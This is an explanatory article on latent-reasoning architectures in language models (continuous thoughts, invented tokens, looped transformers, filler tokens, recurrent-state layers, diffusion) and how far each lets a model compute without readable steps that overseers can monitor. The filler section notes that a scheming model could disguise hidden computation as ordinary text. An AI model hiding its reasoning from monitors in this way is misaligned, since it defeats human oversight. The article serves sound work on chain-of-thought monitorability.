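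To see how the models use a mixture, Wu and colleagues then compared predictions at nearly a million steps. They gave the model the full mixture, only the most likely token, or only the second most likely. The full mixture and the most likely token led to almost the same next prediction, while the second most likely token usually led to a completely different one. The researchers also built mixtures of 60% one word and 40% another and tracked them through the layers. Continuations of both words appeared in the first two or three layers, and then those of the weaker word faded. The model was in effect picking the most likely token every time, which tends to make text repetitive.

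Adding controlled randomness to the mixture weights improved soft thinking enough to beat written reasoning by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average. Wu and colleagues suspect that ordinary training causes the single-track behaviour, since it only shows a model one token at a time. Their result is therefore evidence against parallel search in models not trained to use mixtures, but it doesn't settle what a model like Coconut might learn.

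### New tokens without human meaning

Abstract chain of thought still uses discrete tokens, but the tokens have no meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to the vocabularies of three models with three to eight billion parameters. Before answering, each model may write up to 128 of these tokens and nothing else.

The new tokens start out with random embeddings, so the model has to learn a use for them. Ramji and colleagues first show it the question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. They block attention from the answer to the written solution, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the positions of the new tokens. Next they drop the written solution and train the model to produce the strings from the question alone. After three rounds of this, they use reinforcement learning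 to reward strings that lead to good answers.

Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models, got 90.8% on the maths test MATH-500 and produced 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The same model with a written chain of thought got 92.6% and used 1,671 tokens. A version trained only on questions and answers got 85.8%, so the new tokens appear to add about five points. Their order also matters, since shuffling them lowered the score by almost eight points.

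Harder problems still seem to require writing. On AIME 2025, the model scored 24.4% and produced 3,438 tokens per problem. If the limit of 128 new tokens applied there too, more than 3,300 of the tokens per problem were ordinary text.

A token chosen from a set of 64 invented symbols carries only six bits, far less than a hidden state, but it is no easier for an overseer to read. This is why Redwood's rule for readable steps excludes such symbols.

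### Writing and feeding back at the same time

The full-bandwidth transformer doesn't replace any text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, have the model write tokens as usual and feed back the last hidden state along with each one. If *h* is that hidden state and *e* is the embedding of the token the model has just written, the next input is

*W*H*h* ⊙ σ(*W*G*e*)

*W*H and *W*G are learned tables of weights, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each part is kept. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

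Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens of text. The table shows results, in percent, after further training to follow instructions. The last column is for a standard model trained on two and a half times as much text.

| Test | Standard, 400B | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, question read twice | Standard, 1T |
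|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

When the model reads the question twice, it scores one to three points higher than the standard model with the same amount of text, but training it takes 28% more compute. Before instruction training, the models also tended to write shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if some of the working had moved into the hidden states. This effect was weaker after instruction training, possibly because the example solutions came from ordinary written reasoning.

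Wang and colleagues point out that writing *T* tokens with *L* layers takes about *T* × *L* steps with or without feedback. In a standard model, every path of that length runs through the tokens, but with feedback, one also runs through the hidden states alone. A full-bandwidth model could in principle write "um" at every step and still get to the end of the chain of boxes. Its opaque serial depth therefore grows with the length of the text, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

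### Do the thoughts carry the reasoning?

The ProsQA results suggest that a model can score well with continuous thoughts while hardly using them. The direct way to test whether a model uses its thoughts is to change them and see whether its answers change.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of seven to eight billion parameters in the Coconut style, then replaced each model's thoughts on a question with those it had produced for another question. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points. Swapping written chains of thought in the same way lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points. The test was not entirely fair to Coconut, because the models had learned to use their thoughts on logic puzzles, and many MMLU questions need more knowledge than reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of Coconut-style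 thoughts in chess, likewise attributes the model's performance more to its trained weights than to its use of the thoughts as a scratchpad.

Continuous thoughts seem to matter more for arithmetic than for common-sense questions. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (February 2026), Li, Bai and colleagues replaced single thoughts with zeros in Coconut and CODI models of up to four billion parameters. On GSM8K, removing one of the six thoughts changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. When the models had to answer early, each additional thought let them solve more of the maths problems, but thoughts after the first few helped little on the common-sense questions.

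The thoughts don't seem to work like a chain, though. Li, Bai and colleagues measured how much changing one step affected each later step. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In the latent models, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last. A model that works this way does fewer steps in sequence than it has thoughts.

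Li, Bai and colleagues also looked for signs that the models keep several options open. They chose yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts. The answer the model would have given at each step settled early on yes or no, but a more direct reading of the hidden states still showed support for the other answer until the last step. This is some evidence that alternatives survive in the thoughts but have little effect on the answer.

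Newer models rely on their thoughts more. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, built agents from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These agents think in hidden states and switch to text to use tools and for important steps. When the 14B agent received thoughts from a different problem, its MATH-500 score fell from 88.2% to 48.6%. But when Zou and colleagues replaced each thought with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token, the score was still 87.2%. These thoughts are close to being words because training pulls each one towards the embedding of the token at the same point in a written solution.

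The full-bandwidth models also use much less hidden depth than their design allows. Wang and colleagues tried to recover the hidden states behind four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, from the text alone. Three parallel passes through the model's 24 layers, or 72 layers in a row, were enough to predict the same next token at 99.88% of positions. So few passes could not have reproduced a long hidden computation carried from token to token.

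### What makes training difficult

Training on written text is fast because the text already exists, so the hardware can process every position at once. Continuous thoughts have to be computed one at a time, because each thought is the input to the next step. Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence to train on a problem with *n* thoughts, which is tolerable for six thoughts but not for thousands.

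Wang and colleagues get around this with a small number of parallel passes. The first is an ordinary pass over the whole text. Each later pass combines every token with the hidden state that the previous pass computed one position earlier, processing all positions simultaneously. They used one pass for the first 75% of training, two for another 22% and three for the remaining 3%. Without the three-pass stage, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training, whereas models trained with it remained stable even after a thousand passes. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) instead refines all the thoughts together over several rounds, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of rounds, not the number of thoughts.

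Continuous thoughts also make it harder to calculate useful gradients, which measure how much each weight contributed to a mistake. Training calculates them by working backwards through every thought, multiplying by another factor each time. After many steps, the product tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, so an early thought gets hardly any useful signal. The new methods mostly avoid this problem. With three passes, Wang and colleagues' training covers a chain of only two token steps. Zou and colleagues give each thought its own target, the written token it stands in for.

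In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so the attempts must differ and each must have a probability. Written tokens meet both conditions because the model picks each one at random according to its probabilities. A hidden state is fully determined by the input, so repeated attempts would be identical and there would be no probability to raise. Soft thinking with random weights produces varied mixtures with a known probability, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) builds a reinforcement learning method on this. It also warns that a model may start to repeat itself or reason badly when it encounters unfamiliar mixtures.

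Zou and colleagues instead apply reinforcement learning only to the text between the thoughts. They record the thoughts from each attempt and feed them back in unchanged when they update the model, so the probabilities of the written tokens are well defined. With this method, the 14B agent got 88.2% on MATH-500 and 43.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.4% and 40.8% for a text-only agent with the same base model and training budget. The hybrid agents used 35% to 55% fewer tokens, depending on model size. Coconut, which they also trained at 14B, got 61.2% on MATH-500, while ordinary fine-tuning on text got 83.8%.

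Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models with continuous thoughts at up to 14 billion parameters, and have trained models with hidden-state feedback from scratch at up to one billion. Wang and colleagues propose ways to add reinforcement learning to their models but have not tried them. In both projects, the training signal passes back through at most a few hidden steps. Neither project has trained a model to carry out a long hidden computation and learn from whether it succeeded.

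## How do looped transformers work, and what do they gain?

A looped transformer feeds hidden states back into an earlier layer at the same position in the text, while continuous thoughts go to the next position. In the boxes example, a block of layers that can follow three links per run would have followed six after its second run and nine after its third, with no notes written in between.

Looped models also avoid much of the difficulty of training with continuous thoughts. Each loop can process every position in a text at once, so four loops take four passes however long the text is. This has let researchers train looped models on trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

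Looped transformers go back to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. It applied one shared block of layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions could vary by token.

### Huginn

The first looped language model with several billion parameters was Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has three parts. Two opening layers turn the input tokens *x* into hidden states *e*, a core of four layers runs *r* times, and two closing layers turn the result into a prediction:

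*e* = opening(*x*)

*s*i = core(*e*, *s*i−1), for *i* = 1 to *r*

prediction = closing(*s*r)

The starting state *s*0 is random noise. The core receives *e* again in every loop, because otherwise the result would depend on that noise. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

During training, the number of loops varies randomly, with an average of 32. It is usually below that average but occasionally much higher, so the model has to produce sensible predictions at many depths. The training signal passes back through only the last eight loops, which limits the compute and memory needed when the number of loops is high.

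Geiping and colleagues failed twice before they trained a working model. In one attempt, the hidden states of all the tokens in a text became the same. In the other, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, so it predicted no better with 32 loops than with one. They fixed these problems by changing how the layers rescale their hidden states and by making smaller updates to the weights.

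The final model has 3.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them in the core. It trained on about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. Training used nearly as much computation as it would have for a standard model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows how the model's scores, in percent, changed with the number of loops. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
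|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

Scores on recall of simple facts levelled off early, while scores on harder tasks kept improving with more loops. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the model solved none with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the answer format was graded. It also wrote out its working on that test, so the loops supplemented a chain of thought rather than replacing it. The model also benefited from more loops when prompts were longer. On a harder set of science questions, scores levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, and after about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 worked examples.

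To isolate the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained a second model with the same parameter count and data that ran the core only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model scored 9% on GSM8K and the second model scored 2%. The gap on SciQ was relatively smaller, at 81% to 73%. The looped model also did many times more computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether looping is the best use of that computation.

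Huginn can also stop early once another loop barely changes its prediction, even though it wasn't trained to do so. It took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. In another experiment, each token started from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, which reduced the number of loops needed by one or two. This lets Huginn pass hidden results from token to token, much as a model with continuous thoughts does, so its opaque serial depth grows with the length of the text.

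### Ouro

The strongest openly available evidence for looping comes from Ouro, a pair of models from ByteDance and several universities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as much text as Huginn was trained on (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Ouro loops the entire stack, with no separate opening or closing layers. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops but cut the number to four because the prediction error kept jumping.

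Four loops take each token through 192 layers in the larger Ouro model, about three times as many as in Gemma 3 27B. By Redwood's rule of thumb, with a width of 2,048 and a context of 65,536 tokens, that gives an NLS depth of roughly 192 × (44 + 16 + 17), or 14,800. Ouro is deep for its size, but this is still below 17,000, the highest figure Sheffield and colleagues found among open models that reason in text.

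Ouro learns when to stop looping. After each loop, a small added component called an exit gate uses the hidden state to compute a probability of stopping there. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.6 after the third, the chance of having stopped is 0.2 after one loop, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 0.84 after three. The user sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop where this cumulative probability reaches it. In this example, the model would run two loops with a threshold of 0.5 and three with a threshold of 0.8.

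The gate is hard to train because later loops usually predict slightly better, so training shifts probability toward them. Those loops then receive more of the training signal and improve further, until the model always uses every loop. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards spreading the probability over different loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only if another loop lowers the prediction error by a meaningful amount. On MMLU, the model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four.

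The next table compares the larger Ouro with two bigger standard models, before any of them had extra training in reasoning.

| Test | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

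These models differ in more than looping. The last stage of Ouro's training contained many questions with worked solutions, which may explain part of its lead on MATH-500. After training for written reasoning, Qwen3 8B scored 73% on the AIME 2024 contest to Ouro's 65%, though Ouro was slightly ahead on a set of olympiad problems.

The comparison also favours Ouro because running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running 10.4 billion once. Ouro therefore saves memory for weights but not computation. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Ouro 2.6B scored 26.7% on AIME 2026 after a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the intermediate loops, compared with 3.3% for Qwen3 4B after a more standard method, but Ouro used far more computation per token. Zhu and colleagues' attempts at reinforcement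 learning had brought no improvement, partly because fast software for generating text is designed for models in which every token takes the same path.

### Stored knowledge and the use of it

Zhu and colleagues tested whether loops let a model store more information or make better use of what it has stored. To measure storage, they invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, each with a randomly chosen gender, birth date, university, major and employer. Because the facts were random, a model could not work out any that it had not stored. They trained small models on the biographies and calculated from the models' predictions how much information each had stored. Models with one loop and models with four both stored about two bits per parameter.

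The test of how well models use knowledge was nested arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A model might have to compute (*a* × *b*) + *c* with many more operations nested inside, and give the answer without written working. It needs to know little beyond the basic results for numbers up to 22, but has to combine them in the right order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for expressions with up to 10, 16 or 24 operations.

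| Model | Layers run per token | 10 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 12 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, run once | 6 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 12 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 different layers | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

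Looping helped every model, and on the longest expressions three layers run four times did far better than twelve different layers. This may be because the same arithmetic rules apply at every level of nesting, so a looped model can learn them once and reuse them, while a standard model has to learn them separately in each layer that needs them. These were small models trained on a single task, but the task is close to the one that matters for the text bottleneck, which is doing a calculation with many dependent steps without writing anything down.

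### What repetition adds in theory

Repeating a block, instead of running it once, lets the depth grow with the input while the number of parameters stays fixed. In the earlier task of tracking five objects through a long list of rearrangements, if a block can merge each neighbouring pair of rearrangements into one, a single run shortens a list of 1,000 to 500. Ten runs reduce it to one rearrangement, which gives the objects' final positions, and twenty runs are enough for a list of a million.

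In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton and determine whether two points in a graph are connected. Under the usual conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer that applies a fixed number of layers can do either task for inputs of every length.

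With enough loops, a looped transformer can in principle run any program. Giannou and colleagues showed this in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) by building a fixed set of layers that acts like a simple processor, with the input serving as both program and memory. The primer *Looped Transformers* lists memory edits, branches and function calls among the operations such a model can perform. The number of loops determines how long the program can run. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues proved that a model with *T* loops can simulate *T* steps of written chain-of-thought reasoning.

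A model that follows three links per loop would still need seventeen loops for the fifty closed boxes, and the theorems apply only when the number of loops grows with the size of the problem. A model such as Ouro, which never uses more than four loops, is formally a deeper transformer with a fixed number of layers.

Some very small networks rely much more on repetition to solve puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network with seven million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer to a sudoku, a maze or a puzzle made of coloured grids. The network scored 45% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, more than many large language models at the time. But it trains on only one kind of puzzle at a time. A puzzle such as a sudoku also contains everything needed to solve it, whereas using language requires knowing many facts, and at two bits per parameter, seven million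 parameters would hold less than two megabytes. Extra loops also seem to help language models less. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) note that models for small artificial tasks can keep improving when they run more loops than in training, but they found that language models soon stop improving.

### Equal parameters, equal depth and equal compute

Whether looping is worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. A model that runs three layers four times has as many parameters as a standard three-layer model but does much more computation. Compared with a model of the same width that has twelve different layers, it has the same depth and does the same computation per token, with a quarter of the parameters. Researchers can also give both designs the same total computation and choose the best split between model size, loops and training text for each.

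Looped models clearly outperform standard models when only the parameter count and training data are held equal. Prairie and colleagues looped the middle third of a standard model's layers eight times. At 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on a broad collection of tests from 25.5 to 28.4. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1, nearly matching the standard model with 1.3 billion. However, running a third of the layers eight times takes about 3.3 times as much computation per token.

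At equal depth and equal training compute, standard models come out ahead. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models in which every token passed through 20 layers. Four of these layers ran once. The other 16 were either all different or consisted of a shared block of 8, 4 or 2 layers that ran 2, 4 or 8 times. They then fitted a formula for the models' error in predicting unseen text:

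error = *E* + *A*(*N*once + *r*^φ *N*rec)^−α + *B* *D*^−β

*N*once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, *N*rec the number in the looped block, *r* the number of loops and *D* the number of training tokens. *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The exponent φ measures how much the extra loops help. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

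Schwethelm and colleagues measured φ as 0.46, so a block that runs four times is equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore predicts text as well as a standard model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. The gap didn't close when they trained two models with about twenty times the largest training budget in the main experiment.

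How much a loop helps depends on the design. Passing the training signal back through only half of the loops, a common way to save computation, lowers φ to 0.38. Carrying two parallel streams of hidden states from loop to loop raises φ to 0.65, and models with two loops then match or beat the standard ones at some budgets. The 0.46 figure comes from one design, so it may not be the upper limit.

Loops did better in a different comparison at equal training compute, by Prairie and colleagues. They also fixed the number of parameters, so additional compute could go only to more loops or more text. With 140 million parameters and the least compute, a model without loops scored 7.9 and the best looped one 7.6. With 64 times as much compute, the looped model led by 16.2 to 15.0. A small model gains less and less from additional text, so at some point it helps more to process each token more thoroughly.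 For every tenfold increase in compute, the best number of loops grew by a factor of about 2.5 and the best amount of text by a factor of about six.

The two studies are compatible. Looping is a good use of extra computation when a developer can't make the model bigger, for instance because it has to fit on a phone. If the developer can add parameters, doing so improves predictions more than looping does, at least at the sizes tested so far.

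Prediction error may understate the benefit of loops, though, because much of it depends on knowing facts, which loops don't help to store. Schwethelm and colleagues report that in Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, looped models had higher prediction error than unlooped models at equal compute and did worse on factual questions, but did as well or better on reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues' own tests showed no consistent difference on maths word problems or simple reasoning tasks, and they consider the question open. Their models may have been too small to show a difference.

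Computation also matters when a model is answering, because the model could use it to write a longer chain of thought instead of looping. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding loops to Qwen3-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, and retraining it. On AIME problems, the looped versions gained about 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points from each doubling of computation, compared with 1.8 for the standard version. But they were less accurate than the standard version at every level of computation that both covered.

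The reason seems to be that most tokens don't need a second loop. In a model with two loops, the second made almost no difference to the prediction for 52% of tokens and made it worse for another 22%. You et al. then trained a version that decides for each token whether to loop again. With the same computation, it beat the standard model's best AIME score by about 3.4 points, and its advantage grew as the maximum number of loops rose from two to eight. If this holds for larger models, they would concentrate hidden computation on the tokens where it changes the outcome.

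### One extra loop for a coding model

The largest test of different loop counts so far comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*. They trained models with seven billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text and code, using one to four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software projects, the results were striking:

| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | Average of ten tests |
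|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 34.3 |

The drop after two loops probably has to do with a shortcut in the design. In an ordinary looped model, a token's second loop has to wait for its first. In LoopCoder-v2, the second loop starts from the previous token's first-loop result, which is already available, so the hardware can run the loops in parallel. But this means each loop works partly with information meant for a neighbouring token. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that this mismatch was about equally large in every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrank quickly after the second. Later loops also tended to reverse part of what the previous loop had done.

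Ouro, which doesn't use this shortcut, kept improving on most tests up to four loops. So although the LoopCoder-v2 results are strong evidence that a second loop can help a capable model a great deal, they are much weaker evidence that a third necessarily hurts.

### Running more loops than in training

Current looped models stop improving if someone keeps adding loops after training. This should ease an overseer's worry that a model could be made to reason in its hidden states for as long as someone likes. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of extra loops levelled off near the average number used in training. Other models get worse with too many loops. The version of Ouro 2.6B trained for written reasoning scored 3% on AIME 2024 with one loop, 70% with three, 65% with four and 39% with eight.

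*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this decline in small models that add four-digit numbers. How the models failed depended on where each layer rescales its hidden states. In one arrangement, every loop adds to the state without limit, so its values grow until later layers can no longer use them. In the other, the values stay within bounds, but the state settles at a point that no longer gives the right answer.

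A similar problem can make training fail. Prairie and colleagues describe each loop as multiplying the old state by a learned table of weights, then adding the input again and the output of the layers. If the multiplication stretches the state by 10% in each loop, 32 loops make it 21 times as large. If it shrinks the state by 10%, only 3% of the original remains after 32 loops. In the runs that failed, the learned weights stretched the state. Prairie and colleagues built their model so that the multiplication can only shrink the state, and it trained reliably at settings where earlier looped designs failed.

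Yang, Han and colleagues instead penalise the model during training if small changes in the state grow from one loop to the next, and they vary the number of loops at random. The state then tends to converge to a fixed point, where another loop changes nothing. On addition, this let the models run many more loops without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, extra loops still lowered accuracy, but by less. After eight loops, Ouro 1.4B was 20% below its best score without the method and 8% below with it.

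This remedy limits what extra loops can do, because further loops don't change a state that has reached a fixed point. A model that is stable for a hundred loops may have finished its reasoning after ten. The number of loops, like opaque serial depth, is therefore only an upper bound on hidden serial computation. A developer who wanted a longer hidden computation would have to train the model to do it.

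### Delay and memory

Looping also makes a model slower and increases its memory use. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that in an ordinary looped model, both the delay before each token and the size of the KV cache grow in proportion to the number of loops. Each loop can start only after the previous one finishes, and each stores its own keys and values.

Looping can greatly increase the memory a model needs. In Ouro 2.6B, each of the 48 layers stores a key and a value, of 2,048 numbers each, for every token. At two bytes per number, a text of 32,768 tokens needs about 13 gigabytes of cache for one loop and 52 gigabytes for four, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the model's weights. Developers can avoid most of this memory use by sharing one cache between loops, though that can affect how deep the hidden computation goes.

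Loops could make up for their extra computation by shortening written reasoning, since every token a model leaves out saves a pass and an entry in the cache. A model that loops four times over all its layers would have to write about a quarter as much to use no more computation than one without loops. But writing less may reduce accuracy. When Yang, Guo and colleagues trained their two-loop model to write out its reasoning, its score on a set of programming problems rose from 35.4% to 62.3%. In their tests, loops and written reasoning together improved performance more than the two did separately, which gives developers of looped models a practical reason to keep the chain of thought.

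## What other designs let a model compute without readable steps?

Looping and continuous thoughts both lengthen the chain of computation between one readable token and the next. Other designs also let a model compute more without writing more text. Some only add parallel computation, and the rest carry an unreadable state forward from one token, draft or session to the next. How much depth that state adds depends mainly on how the model updates it.

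### Pauses and filler

A pause token carries no information and only gives the model another position to compute in. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) put 10 or 50 pause tokens after each question and ignored the model's output until the last one. If a question has 40 tokens, each layer normally computes 40 hidden states before the answer begins. With 10 pause tokens, each layer computes 50, and the extra 10 can combine information from the question in other ways.

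A model with one billion parameters, trained with pauses throughout, gained about 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, but only one point on the maths problems in GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only in the final stage of training, the gains were smaller and less common, and the GSM8K score fell.

Filler tokens work the same way but use ordinary characters, such as a row of dots. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested them on a puzzle called 3SUM. In a small version, the model gets 05, 75, 22 and 13 and must decide whether any three of them add up to 00 when each column is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. Here 75, 22 and 13 do, because both columns add up to 10.

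Four inputs make six pairs, so the model can use one dot for each pair. In one layer, the model adds up the pair at every dot, which gives 35 at the dot for 22 and 13. In the next layer, it searches at every dot for a third input that brings the sum to 00, and at this dot it finds 75. At the answer token, it then only has to check whether the search succeeded at any dot.

A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved the puzzle perfectly with filler dots, but did badly on longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps. Learning to use the dots was hard, though. The training data had to include written solutions that worked out the pair sums independently of each other. Solutions in which later steps built on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, weren't enough.

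Dots don't help with the fifty closed boxes, for the same reason that writing "um" doesn't. Passing information from one dot to the next uses up a layer, and more dots add positions but no layers.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves a general version of this. With a fixed number of layers, and filler that may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0. That limit already applied to transformers without filler, so filler lets them reach the limit but not exceed it. Adding loops raises the limit. If the number of loops can grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length, transformers with filler can solve everything that circuits of majority gates can solve at that depth. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that this dependence on depth holds across many variations in the design.

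Filler didn't improve the scores of older commercial models such as GPT-3.5 on common tests, but it helps some newer models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a two-step question from 61% to 70%. The model could already do two steps in one pass, so the filler presumably made the steps more reliable rather than letting the model do more of them.

Filler can be hard for an overseer to spot because it can look like ordinary text. Pfau and colleagues point out that a model could repeat the question, or write any other text that takes little computation, and use those positions for unrelated computation. A scheming model might compare many options this way, but a plan in which each step depends on the one before would still be limited by the number of layers.

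### Folding written steps into one pass

A developer can also train a model to skip steps it used to write. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did this with multiplication. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, their model first learned to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer, 408. The researchers then deleted the working a little at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training the model until it went straight from the question to the answer. Coconut's training removes written steps in a similar way but replaces them with continuous thoughts.

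Deng and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. A written solution takes 246 tokens. When they trained the same model only on questions and answers, it solved none of the nine-digit problems and only 29% of four-digit ones.

The 12 layers don't have to carry out the 246 steps in sequence, because the partial products in a multiplication don't depend on each other. A model can compute them in parallel and add them up in a few rounds. The written solution is long largely because a model writes one token at a time. The method worked less well on word problems. On GSM8K, the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B scored 51% after this training, compared with 68% with written working and 38% after training on answers alone.

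Folding leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, but it removes writing that the model tended to do without needing it.

### Layers with a running state

In ordinary attention, the KV cache grows with every token. Mamba and DeltaNet layers instead summarize the text so far in a fixed-size state, which they update at each token. They resemble the recurrent network described earlier, whose depth grows with the length of the text, but they use a simpler update, which software can also compute in parallel.

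Suppose the state is a single number *s*, and each token changes it to *as* + *b*. The values of *a* and *b* come from the layer below and don't depend on *s*. After two tokens, the state is

*a*2(*a*1*s* + *b*1) + *b*2 = (*a*2*a*1)*s* + (*a*2*b*1 + *b*2)

Two updates in a row again give a number times *s* plus another number, so software can merge them into one before *s* is known. It can merge neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merge the results, and cover a million tokens in twenty rounds. An older kind of recurrent network also applies a function such as ReLU to the state after every token. Its updates don't merge this way, so it generally has to process the text in order.

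DeltaNet layers store values under keys in a table of numbers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a version called Kimi Delta Attention. For each token, the layer looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference into the table. Older entries fade at a separate rate for each row. The layer can also merge these updates, but this requires multiplying whole tables, which takes more depth than multiplying single numbers. Redwood Research therefore estimates a somewhat larger increase in depth for DeltaNet than for Mamba, and classes both increases as moderate.

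Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses this design at large scale. The launch post by Kimi (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens. According to the Kimi model card, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, and the other 24 use a form of ordinary attention. So in most layers, an unreadable state passes from token to token. But because the updates merge, the depth is far less than a million updates in strict sequence would give.

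### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models write many tokens at once by repeatedly revising a draft. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the Google model mentioned earlier, which has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them at a time. The model starts with 256 random tokens. In each round it predicts all 256 positions together, keeps its most confident predictions and fills the remaining positions with new random tokens. It stops when its predictions are confident and no longer change, which takes about 12 rounds on average and at most 48. It then makes that block final and starts the next one. The design is meant to increase speed, and the model produces about 20 tokens per forward pass, or 1,500 per second on a single processor.

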